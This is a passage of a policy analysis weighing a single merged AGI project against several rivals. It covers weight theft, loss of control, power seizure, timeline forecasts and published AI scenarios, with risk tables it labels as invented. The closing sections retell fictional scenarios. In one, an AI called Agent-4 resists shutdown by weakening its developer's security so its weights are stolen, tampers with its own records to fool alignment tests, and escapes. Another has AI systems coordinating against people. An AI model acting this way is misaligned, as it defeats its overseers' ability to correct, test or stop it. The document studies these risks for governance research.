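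That may still be too far behind. If the best model can do AI research alone and the model with a tenth of its effective compute can't, buyers will still depend on human researchers while the leader progresses faster. Buyers also need enough chips to run what they buy. The leader has a reason to understate its effective compute, and an auditor would find the figure hard to check because it depends on secret algorithms. Every sale also creates another copy to protect from theft. The rule requires rival projects that can buy the model, so it suits a world with a dominant company better than one where the government has closed the others.

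Davidson and Hadshar think that such measures, combined with outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses AI, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well, though the leader would still be hugely powerful. They had not seen a plan for a single project that they considered close to robust enough.

### Sharing control between countries

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could replace the present anarchy between states with a hierarchy, and that fear of being overtaken could destabilise relations before any state had such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the only country with powerful AI could reassure the others. That country could write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its models follow, use hardware to prevent certain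 capabilities, or change who may authorise war. Other governments would need to be able to verify these steps and believe that the country would not reverse them.

An international project would give some of those governments a direct say. Under the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the systems and when to deploy them or release their weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. Half the data centres would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, and each member would hold part of the encrypted weights.

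The requirement for six founding members matters more than the share of votes. The plan lets companies and individuals buy up to 23 per cent of the equity, but only countries can vote. If outside investors bought all 23 per cent and the project counted votes only among countries, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. The only formal limit on the United States would then be the need for the other founders' agreement.

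The technical safeguards are also uncertain. The plan calls for splitting the weights only if this is feasible, and a system in constant use needs usable weights somewhere. A government that seized the American data centres while the system was running might get those weights, unless another member used its kill switch in time.

An international project would face fewer outside checks than a purely American one, but its members could check one another. Forethought notes that rivals could threaten a single country with war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the main chip-supplying countries would be harder to threaten or stop. If its members agreed, or if the United States overrode them, the project would be more powerful than an American one. Forethought accepts that an international project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies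 would.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes a plan that doesn't start with a merger. The United States would pause frontier development for a month when AI crossed stated capability thresholds, and convene other countries to draft treaties. Like the comparison of one project with several, this plan ties the decision to capability. However, a month's pause would use up a third of a three-month lead and hardly affect a 24-month one.

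Another option is to control the gap directly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a coalition that would develop several AGIs together, with members doing their training runs at the same time on their own computers. No member would be far ahead if they all kept to the schedule. They would need to inspect one another's data centres closely, because a member that secretly started a run early could get far ahead.

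## Changing the timelines and the number of projects

The danger of a given level of capability depends partly on how prepared the world is when a project reaches it, and therefore on when that happens. A merger might change the date by a few months, but forecasters' estimates of it differ by decades. A change of that size affects one project and several by different amounts, so an analyst has to repeat the comparison with more than one timeline.

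### What more time improves

Defences against theft take years to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that AI companies could reach the top two of RAND's security levels through quick fixes over a few months. A project that reached the threshold in 2027 would therefore be little better protected than today's companies, whether it was the only project or one of five. A project that reached it in 2036 could already have had SL5, the highest level, for years if someone had funded the work.

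Governments also need time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that progress in machine learning cannot by itself keep dangerous systems from malicious users, or produce an agreement that removes a losing country's reason to start a preventive war. Those tasks need laws, treaties and institutions, which democracies can only create so quickly. A race makes this work harder because it rewards secrecy, which hinders public debate.

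Some preparation is useful at any pace. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. These measures are not meant to win the race or slow it. With longer timelines, a government could finish more of this work before the threshold, but it could also put off starting.

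### Safety research at double speed

Supporters of racing often argue that safety research needs capable systems, both to study and to do the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a project racing at double speed replaces its systems twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability and learn less before the next level arrives.

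Both sides can be right. As a hypothetical example, suppose that safety researchers produce one unit of useful results a month with level-1 systems, two with level-2 systems and four with level-3 systems.

| Units of safety results | 12 months at each level | 6 months at each level |
|---|---|---|
| By month 12 | 12 | 18 |
| By month 18 | 24 | 42 |
| When level 4 arrives | 84 | 42 |

The faster project knows more about safety than the slower one on any given date, but when it reaches level 4 it knows only half as much as the slower project will when it gets there. Comparing the two on the same date therefore makes racing look helpful.

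The calculation assumes that both projects put the same effort into safety each month. A project that doubled its monthly safety effort along with its speed would get as much safety work done as the slower project, except where one experiment has to wait for the result of another. A merged project that went faster because it had pooled everyone's chips could do this. Racing companies probably would not, since competition draws people and computing power towards capability research.

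### Keeping capability within the safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes the aim of the research as keeping a developer's capability frontier within its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far, and the range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he names three things that help: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which shows how close the frontier is to the range's limit; and capability restraint, the ability to stop or change course before crossing that limit.

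Suppose a developer's frontier is at level 6 and rises by three levels a year, while its safety range reaches level 10 and rises by two. The frontier overtakes the range after four years, at level 18. If the developer moves twice as fast but safety research continues at the same pace, the frontier overtakes the range after one year, at level 12. If safety research also moves twice as fast, this happens after two years, again at level 18. A short timeline is therefore dangerous to the extent that safety research does not speed up along with development.

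With several projects, each has its own frontier and range, and one reckless project can cause a disaster even if the others are careful. Carlsmith thinks that many of these dynamics get worse as the number of actors increases, though developers can also extend one another's ranges by sharing research. Competition weakens restraint the most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that evaluations lose much of their value if competitive pressure keeps a developer from stopping when it finds a danger.

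Carlsmith grants that the model leaves a lot out. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of probability, so the edge of the range depends on how much risk somebody is willing to accept.

### What more time may worsen

Delay also has disadvantages, some of them permanent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a global pause. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are now in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors could find them. As more chips spread to more countries through ordinary sales, smuggling or stockpiling, governments will find it harder to locate them all. Barnett considers geopolitical changes and the spread of chips difficult to reverse, and better training methods and the release of a dangerous model almost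 impossible to reverse.

Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less compute every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 in 2024 if algorithms became three times as efficient each year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the required compute falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. For developers catching up with a level that others have already reached, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

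These rates give a rough idea of how soon after the leader a smaller project could reach the same level of capability, even if its stock of chips never grew.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Project with a tenth of the leader's compute | Project with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
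| 50 times | 7 months | 14 months |

Carlsmith uses the 2.8-fold rate in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* to consider how long a pause could last before a rogue project caught up. He expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people and chips would be devoted to capabilities, though automated research could speed it up.

Epoch AI warns that the evidence is poor. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and tests stop being useful too quickly to show long trends. Some improvements work best in very large training runs, which would make it harder for a small project to catch up than the table suggests. Other techniques particularly help projects that are behind, such as distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. An early distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute.

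Cheaper training weakens the case for a merger over longer timelines, because a government that reduced its own projects to one could do little about new ones appearing abroad. It also makes stolen weights less valuable to a thief who could soon train an equally good model. However, very rapid progress in algorithms is hard to reconcile with long timelines, since the threshold would probably not be decades away if algorithms improved fiftyfold a year.

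Society may also become less safe while it waits. Carlsmith thinks the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe could rise as AI spreads the relevant skills faster than defences improve. He also worries about "overhangs", in which progress builds up during a pause and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it.

### Forecasts in December 2026

The shortest recent forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), which predicts when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Of the milestones in use, it is probably the closest to the threshold defined earlier for theft and loss of control. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

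Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much longer timelines. In April and May, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times what the professionals would cost. The panel members predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

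| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 50% by 2047 |

The experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, so they put the overall chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20 per cent.

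Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since a system could replace AI researchers years before it outperformed most professionals in every office job. The survey also closed months before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and his colleagues say this estimate influenced their forecast more than any other single factor. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Lifland's group take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November.

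They checked the forecast in several ways, with central dates for SAR from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods use either METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and an error in its estimate would move most of the dates together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some wider evidence that progress has sped up. It found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason before they answer.

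The longer forecasts have a poor recent record. The panel's median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed METR had already measured one of 3.1 hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

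A forecaster who underestimates test scores may still be right about how long it takes to automate whole occupations. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. But the record of underestimating test scores is a good reason to give the panel's dates less weight than its size and expertise would otherwise justify.

Short forecasts change quickly too. In April Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's next update, in August, changed little. Kokotajlo still gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029 then, but by November he expected it in 2027. Forecasts can change this much in less time than a government would need to carry out a merger, so it should choose an arrangement it could defend on more than one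 timeline.

### One project against three

The example below uses invented numbers to combine the risks of theft, loss of control and seizure of power. The first project reaches the threshold in 2028 with short timelines and in 2036 with long ones. A theft of weights has a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, so a 50 per cent chance of theft adds five percentage points to the total risk.

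| | Chance of theft | Catastrophe from theft | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, one project | 50% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Short timelines, three projects | 70% | 7% | 15% | 3% | 25% |
| Short timelines and hard alignment, one project | 50% | 5% | 30% | 10% | 45% |
| Short timelines and hard alignment, three projects | 70% | 7% | 45% | 3% | 55% |
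| Long timelines, one project | 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Long timelines, three projects | 25% | 2.5% | 6% | 3% | 11.5% |

The reader's figures for the chance of theft are 50 per cent with one project and 70 per cent with three. In the long case, each of the three projects has about a 9 per cent chance of having its weights stolen.

With short timelines, the two arrangements are equally safe. If alignment is three times as hard, one project is ten points safer. With long timelines, three projects are 4.5 points safer, because better security and more research have already reduced the risks that a merger lowers. The risk that a merger raises stays the same and makes up most of the single project's total risk.

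That last result assumes that extra time does nothing to prevent a seizure of power, although a government could use that time to set up courts, auditors and other checks. It also assumes that racing matters less when there is more time, so that three projects have 1.2 times the single project's risk of losing control instead of 1.5 times. If extra time halved the risk of a seizure of power in both arrangements and the ratio stayed at 1.5, the totals would be 11 per cent for one project and 11.5 per cent for three.

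Adding the risks counts some disasters twice, because a dictator cannot seize control of AI that humans have already lost control of. If the risks are independent, the totals for one project and three projects fall to 23.1 and 23.3 per cent with short timelines, 40 and 50 per cent with hard alignment, and 15 and 11 per cent with long timelines. The ranking hardly changes, so addition is good enough for inputs this rough.

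If a merger provokes a rival, the single project can become riskier than the three projects it would otherwise tie with. Suppose that with short timelines a merger alarms China, and the faster race raises the single project's risk of losing control from 10 to 14 per cent. Its total risk becomes 29 per cent, against 25 for three projects. The increase may be larger than four points. Carlsmith gives an example of a race between two countries in which the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if neither rushes and 50 per cent if one does. In such a case each country may be willing to hold back as long as it expects the other to, and a merger that looked like the start of a race could end that restraint.

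The best number of projects need not be one or three. In the same short-timeline case without a provoked rival, we can assume that each of several projects has a 33 per cent chance of theft and that each extra project adds 2.5 points to the risk of losing control. If the risk of a seizure of power is 5 per cent with two projects and 2 per cent with five, the total risk is 23 per cent with two and 31 per cent with five. Two projects do best here because the first rival limits the leader's power the most, while each additional project adds about as much danger as the one before. This fits Davidson's later view that two projects were probably better than one or six.

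### Break-even values

An analyst can also ask what it would take to change the answer. Write T for the chance of theft, k for the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, L for the risk of losing control and P for the risk of a seizure of power, with 1 for one project and m for several. One project is safer when

(Lm − L1) + k × (Tm − T1) > P1 − Pm

The left-hand side is the risk that a merger removes, and the right-hand side is the risk that it adds. Both sides equal 7 points with short timelines, but with long timelines the left side falls to 2.5 points while the right stays at 7. An input's break-even value is the value that makes the two sides equal when the other inputs are held fixed.

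| One project is safer if | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe is above | 10% | 40% |
| the single project's risk of losing control is below | 10% | 0.5% |
| the single project's risk of a seizure of power is below | 10% | 5.5% |

These values are often easier to judge than the totals. Few people could say whether the risk of losing control is 5 or 6 per cent, but many would doubt that any merger could reduce it to half a per cent. With hard alignment and short timelines, one project would be safer as long as its risk of a seizure of power stayed below 20 per cent.

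A government has to choose before it knows which timeline is right, so it can weight the cases by their probability. Suppose that alignment is hard and that this triples the risk of losing control on long timelines too, to 15 per cent with several projects and 18 per cent with one. One project is then ten points safer if timelines are short and 2.5 points more dangerous if they are long, so it is the better choice if the chance of short timelines is above 20 per cent. On these numbers, someone who shares that pessimism should prefer one project if they accept Lifland's forecast, but not if they accept the expert panel's, which gives AGI only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and therefore a lower chance by 2028.

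### Using ranges

Nobody knows much about the inputs, so the table below varies them one at a time over invented ranges instead of relying on single figures. It starts from the short-timelines case in which one project and three are equally dangerous. A positive result means that one project is more dangerous than three.

| Input | Range | One project's total minus three projects' total |
|---|---|---|
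| Chance that a theft leads to catastrophe | 5% to 20% | +1 to −2 points |
| Extra chance of theft with three projects | 10 to 30 points | +1 to −1 |
| Extra risk of losing control with three projects | 0 to 15 points | +5 to −10 |
| Extra risk of a seizure of power with one project | 2 to 15 points | −5 to +8 |

If all four inputs vary at once, the result runs from 19 points in favour of one project to 14.5 points in favour of three. If the inputs are independent and every value within their ranges is equally likely, one project is safer in about 60 per cent of cases, which is too close to half to justify a merger on its own.

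Some of the inputs depend on others. If advanced AI arrives early, theft and loss of control are both more likely. If alignment is hard, loss of control is more likely whether there is one project or several. An analyst should therefore set separate ranges for short and long timelines instead of drawing values from one wide range covering both.

### Counting early arrival once

Both arrangements in the example reach the threshold in the same year, so the differences between them are organisation effects. If a merger would bring the date forward, the analyst has to count the effect of the earlier date, but only once.

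Between 2028 and 2036, the single project's total risk falls from 25 to 16 per cent, or about 1.1 percentage points a year. Arriving six months earlier would add roughly half a point if the risk fell at a steady rate, and more if the first years of research are the most valuable, as Carlsmith expects. The analyst can either add this timing effect to the 2028 figures or re-estimate every risk for mid-2027. Assuming the weaker security of 2027 and then adding a penalty for early arrival would count the effect of the same six months twice.

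The same mistake can favour a merger. The 15 per cent risk of losing control with three projects may already include the effect of racing, which brings the threshold closer. If so, the analyst would count that effect twice by also assuming that the three projects reach the threshold earlier, with less safety research done.

Risks unrelated to AI need separate treatment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and step risks, such as building the first superhuman system, which come from passing through a transition. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1 per cent a year for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. At that rate, waiting from 2028 to 2036 would add 0.8 percentage points of risk whether there is one project or three, which makes delay less attractive but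 does not affect the choice between them.

Carlsmith uses similar figures to ask when delay is worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end all these deaths and all other existential risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. In the example, waiting lowers the risk by an average of 1.1 points a year with one project and 1.7 with three, so delay meets this threshold in both cases.

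### Which inputs have evidence behind them

Timelines and training costs have the most data, since analysts can measure test scores and compute, but the data are still consistent with central dates from 2027 to 2050 and with costs falling by a factor of 2 to 50 each year. Outside assessments give a fair idea of how well the companies defend their weights today, but nobody has measured how likely theft is at each security level. The 10 per cent figure for 2036 also assumes that SL5 will exist and work.

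No theft so far has involved a model dangerous enough to show how often stolen weights would lead to catastrophe. Estimates of the risk from losing control come from surveys and expert judgement. Estimates of how much several projects add to that risk come from theoretical models such as Gan's, whose inputs are partly guesses. There is even less evidence about the risk of a seizure of power, because no organisation has ever had a comparable advantage over everyone else. There is also no public evidence of how China would react to a merger.

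The least certain inputs also affect the result most. With the invented ranges, halving the uncertainty about how much several projects add to the risk of losing control would narrow the range of results by 7.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for completely settling both questions about theft.

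## What published scenario studies hold fixed and what they find

When there is little data, planners often write scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might unfold. Several research groups have written them about advanced AI, with one dominant developer in some scenarios and many in others. To learn from them about the effect of the number of projects, a reader needs to know whether a study holds capability or the date fixed, how many projects each scenario actually has, what else changes with that number, and which scenarios end badly.

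### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. The scenarios assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and they give no dates. In this they resemble the four phases in the CNAS report. They also avoid the question of whether AGI has arrived, which divided players in the Two Moonshots exercises that Predd and colleagues describe.

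The method draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for listing the assumptions behind a plan and the signs that one of them is failing. The team reviewed the literature, drafted an early set of scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them into a final eight, which the interviewees did not see. It chose futures with large effects over likely ones. The interviewers also asked what would probably happen if the US government took over AI development, for instance by nationalising the necessary computing power. The answers would have been useful here, but the published summary groups the interviews by theme and gives no tally.

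The final scenarios combine two kinds of development with four outcomes.

| | The United States gains power | Its adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers in a close race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

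The team designed the grid so that each row has one scenario of each kind. Both rows therefore contain an American success and several disasters, and counting them cannot show which row is safer. Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor, but they base that judgement on the interviews, not on the grid, which would look the same even if centralisation hardly mattered.

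Pavel and colleagues also acknowledge that the two axes are not fully independent. For example, if training becomes cheap, more developers can build AGI and it becomes harder for any one country to dominate. The cost of training then affects both the number of developers and the outcome, and a merger would not change that cost.

The two scenarios in which the United States gains power differ both in how centralised AI development is and in how dangerous the technology is. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The technology favours neither attack nor defence, so it can spread without upsetting the military balance. The United States and its allies pull ahead by adopting it faster and restricting their rivals' access to chips. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so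 the US government takes direct control of development. Foreign developers trail by more than a year. Development is more centralised in the second scenario because the technology is more dangerous, so comparing the two to find the effect of centralisation would partly measure the effect of that danger.

The scenarios in which everybody loses power differ in much the same way. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap to build, export controls fail, and criminals and political radicals obtain powerful systems, as do governments. Some of the systems malfunction and damage infrastructure, but no single system takes over. In The AGI Coup, a few rich companies dominate the market and rush to deploy their systems. The systems coordinate with one another, and people come to depend on them too much to switch them off. The scenario is in the "one developer" row, although it describes several companies racing.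 It differs from The Wild Frontier mainly in assuming that misaligned systems can cooperate against people on a larger scale than research has yet shown.

"One developer" sometimes means a country and sometimes a small group of companies. Cold War 2, a contest between the United States and China, counts as decentralised even if each has a single national project. All the American companies could therefore merge without changing which row the world falls in.

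The scenarios also differ in how capable their AI systems become. The two in which the United States gains power stop at AGI, while the two in which everybody loses power go on to superhuman systems. The outcomes in the second pair may be worse partly because the systems are more capable.

The outcomes measure national power, so they leave out much of the danger of a single project. If a small group used an American project to take over the government, the United States could still gain power over other countries. The New '90s avoids this problem by assuming that policymakers find safe ways to govern AGI and that AGI does not weaken the state.

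The scenarios are more useful as lists of conditions than as a comparison. The New '90s requires foreign developers to stay more than a year behind, which could happen, for example, if security were strict enough to prevent theft. In 2026, the best Chinese developer was only months behind and the companies' security was still weak. A government that merged its AI companies in the hope of reaching this scenario would have to change both.

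### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in the speed of progress as well as the concentration of development. The compute figures in the table come from the study's description of its method.

| Scenario | Developers at or near the frontier | Initial yearly growth of the largest training run | Endings |
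|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Several companies, some of which publish their weights | 2.5× | Cheap, widely used AI; or a wave of automated hacking |
| Big AI | Five American companies | 3× | A European rival keeps the market open; or the five can put pressure on governments |
| Diplomacy | Several American and Chinese companies | 3.25× | An international licensing system; or a fragile pause that starts to break down |
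| Arms Race | One government-led effort in each of the United States and China | 3.25× | War over Taiwan; or an uneasy balance between three blocs |
| Take-off | One American and one Chinese company far ahead of the rest | 3.5× | Abundance under AI management; or AI systems seize power |

The centre defines centralised development as concentrated under a single dominant actor, but all five stories have more than one frontier developer. Big AI, which comes closest to a monopoly in its effects, has five frontier developers. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concede in *Advanced AI*, a paper version of the scenarios, that the two dimensions "are not precisely defined" and that each scenario's placement is approximate.

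The study's five stories all begin in mid-2025 but progress at different speeds, so they differ both in capability and in when they reach a given level. Four years of growth at the initial rates would give Take-off 3.8 times as much compute in its largest training run as Plateau, and the study also assumes that growth slows more in Plateau. Take-off is more dangerous than Plateau mainly because its systems are far more capable. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, but actual progress was speeding up at that point.

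According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team chose its scenarios by first reducing 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories with the help of 20 outside experts. It decided not to estimate how likely any story is.

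One of its filters affects the comparison directly. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think such futures unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy. That is sensible for a government preparing for emergencies, but it partly explains why widely available models lead to trouble in these scenarios.

The two endings of Big AI are the most useful part of the study for this question because they share a history until early 2027. In one, a European company trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. Customers can switch to it, and European governments can resist American lobbying. In the other, an American order stops cloud providers from hosting large open-weight training runs, even abroad, and no European rival emerges. The five American companies quietly divide up the market,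 and some of them threaten to leave Europe if it doesn't weaken its rules.

The scenario supports the view that an extra competitor limits the power of the others, though it shows only that its authors find the mechanism plausible. Five companies are not enough to prevent abuse because they stop competing. Adding a sixth company under a different government helps, which suggests that independence matters as well as number. Even in this scenario, capability differs between the endings. Without a European rival, the five companies concentrate on selling products and so make less progress in automating AI research.

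Arms Race comes closest to depicting an American merger. The president secretly brings the three leading laboratories into one national effort that about 200 people know about. China soon finds out. It combines its own companies into a consortium, pools their chips and stops publishing weights. It also plans to steal American weights but waits for better models, because it expects only one chance. It succeeds in 2027 with the help of an employee who had worked at the leading American company for two years.

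The story includes both sides of the argument about theft. The merger makes China more determined, as Davidson and Hadshar feared, but the timing of the attack depends on what the models can do, as their critic argued. The story cannot show how much the merger added to China's determination, because both governments already regard AI as decisive for national security and China was already looking for ways to catch up before it learned of the American project.

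### Studies that compare policies

In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher compare four courses governments might take: an international halt, an American national project, light regulation much like today's, and sabotage between countries to hold back each other's AI development. They consider the risk unacceptable in all but the halt. Comparing the national project with light regulation comes closest to comparing one project with several, but the national project also aims to give the United States control over AI development worldwide. A merger without that aim might have quite different effects.

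Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman proposed a framework of eight worlds in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, reprinted by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds come from three yes-or-no questions: whether superintelligence is achievable, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman treat the number of American projects as a choice that a government makes within a given world, not as one of the questions that define it. Their framework therefore suits this comparison better than RAND's grid, because the number can change while the surrounding conditions stay the same.

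If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, they see a dilemma between a single project, which would allow strict security, and several laboratories working in parallel, which might reach it faster. If copying is easy, they think a single national champion would add little security, because rivals would soon reproduce whatever it built. This qualifies the analysis of theft, because guarding one set of weights instead of five does little to stop rivals from copying a model by other means.

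One weakness of their framework, which they partly acknowledge, is that American decisions can change the answers to the three questions. If a merger provoked China into racing, the United States would move into a more dangerous world, and comparing one project with several inside the original world would miss this.

### AI 2027 and the four-way race

The AI Futures Project has published two stories that come much closer to a controlled comparison. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose domestic rivals are three to nine months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, a misaligned system whose successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and people remain in control.

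The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story as a race between four companies. OpenBrain now leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only a month and a Chinese company, DeepCent, by more than six months. The author kept the original timeline to change fewer things at once, so readers can compare similar systems at similar dates across the two stories. No other study in this section allows that comparison.

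However, *AI 2027* also has several American companies, so the number of projects did not change. The new story mainly shortens the leader's advantage over the other companies, and the author also changed four other things.

| | *AI 2027* | Four-way race |
|---|---|---|
| American rivals | Three to nine months behind | Two of them one month behind |
| Agent-4's reaction to a shutdown | Accepts it | Escapes |
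| Aligning AI | Harder | Slightly easier |
| US government's response | Less competent | Somewhat more competent |
| AI's ability to persuade and manipulate people | Smaller role | Larger role |

Five differences with two settings each allow 32 combinations, and the project has written up two of them. If the four-way race turns out better, closer competition may be the reason, but so may easier alignment or a more capable government. Agent-4's escape would tend to make the outcome worse, so it may hide some of the benefit.

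The number of leading American projects also falls from three to one during the new story, in about two months. OpenBrain develops Agent-4, the first superhuman AI researcher, in September 2027. Agent-4 knows that its developers may shut it down, so it weakens OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. In October, somebody leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and NeuroMorph merges with Elaris. The government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other's alignment. It orders Agent-4's shutdown, and in November it uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

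Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the story. Competition produced a second system that could help expose the first, and centralisation then directed most of the chips to the safer one. The timing of a merger may matter as much as whether it happens. If the government had merged the companies in January, it would probably have chosen OpenBrain because it was ahead, and Agent-4 might have been the only advanced American system.

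How much this adds depends on whether the government can tell which system is safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single project has a 40 per cent chance of building an aligned system, and that racing lowers this to 30 per cent for each of three companies. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 66 per cent of the time. For waiting and then merging to be the better choice, the government must pick an aligned system in more than 61 per cent of the cases where at least one exists. Choosing at random would achieve about 46 per cent. In the story, the tests give ambiguous results, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The author also admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he himself is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues.

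The author identifies three main effects of a close race. Companies are more reluctant to slow down, which he thinks increases the risk. They also release powerful systems earlier to raise money, which he thinks probably reduces it. Finally, the world ends up with a greater variety of systems, and he considers the effect of this on the risk uncertain.

His argument about early release is another point for having several projects. NeuroMorph, under pressure to sell, releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths and rising unemployment alarm the public while the systems are still fairly weak, so the government reacts faster when it learns about Agent-4. A secretive national project might give no such warning. But nobody can count on this benefit, because it requires an accident serious enough to change policy and small enough to recover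 from.

The story gives racing much less weight than Gan's model does. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends only 3 per cent of its compute on safety, so competition could not reduce that share by much. The author also chose to put little emphasis on racing. In the four-way race, Elaris spends 7 per cent on safety and NeuroMorph raises its share from 4 to 9 per cent. If companies would be careful without rivals, a close race should do more harm than it does in the story.

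The story is also relevant to whether aligned systems can stop misaligned ones. Elara-3's advantages are that its claims are true and that it eventually has most of America's computing power. Agent-4 can break laws, help criminals and threaten mass death, none of which Elara-3 would do without permission. After escaping, Agent-4 spreads its weights around the world, and more than a dozen countries start using it. Neither side wins outright. Elara-3, Agent-4 and DeepCent's system agree to divide the universe beyond Earth, with a quarter going to humanity and Elara-3.

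The peaceful ending is weak evidence that close competition is safe, and the AI Futures Project does not present the outcome as safe. The scenario's author thinks it plausible that the agreement would collapse into a world war, and says he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found the chain of events a little too fast and too optimistic, although he had often seen similar ones in the group's tabletop exercises.

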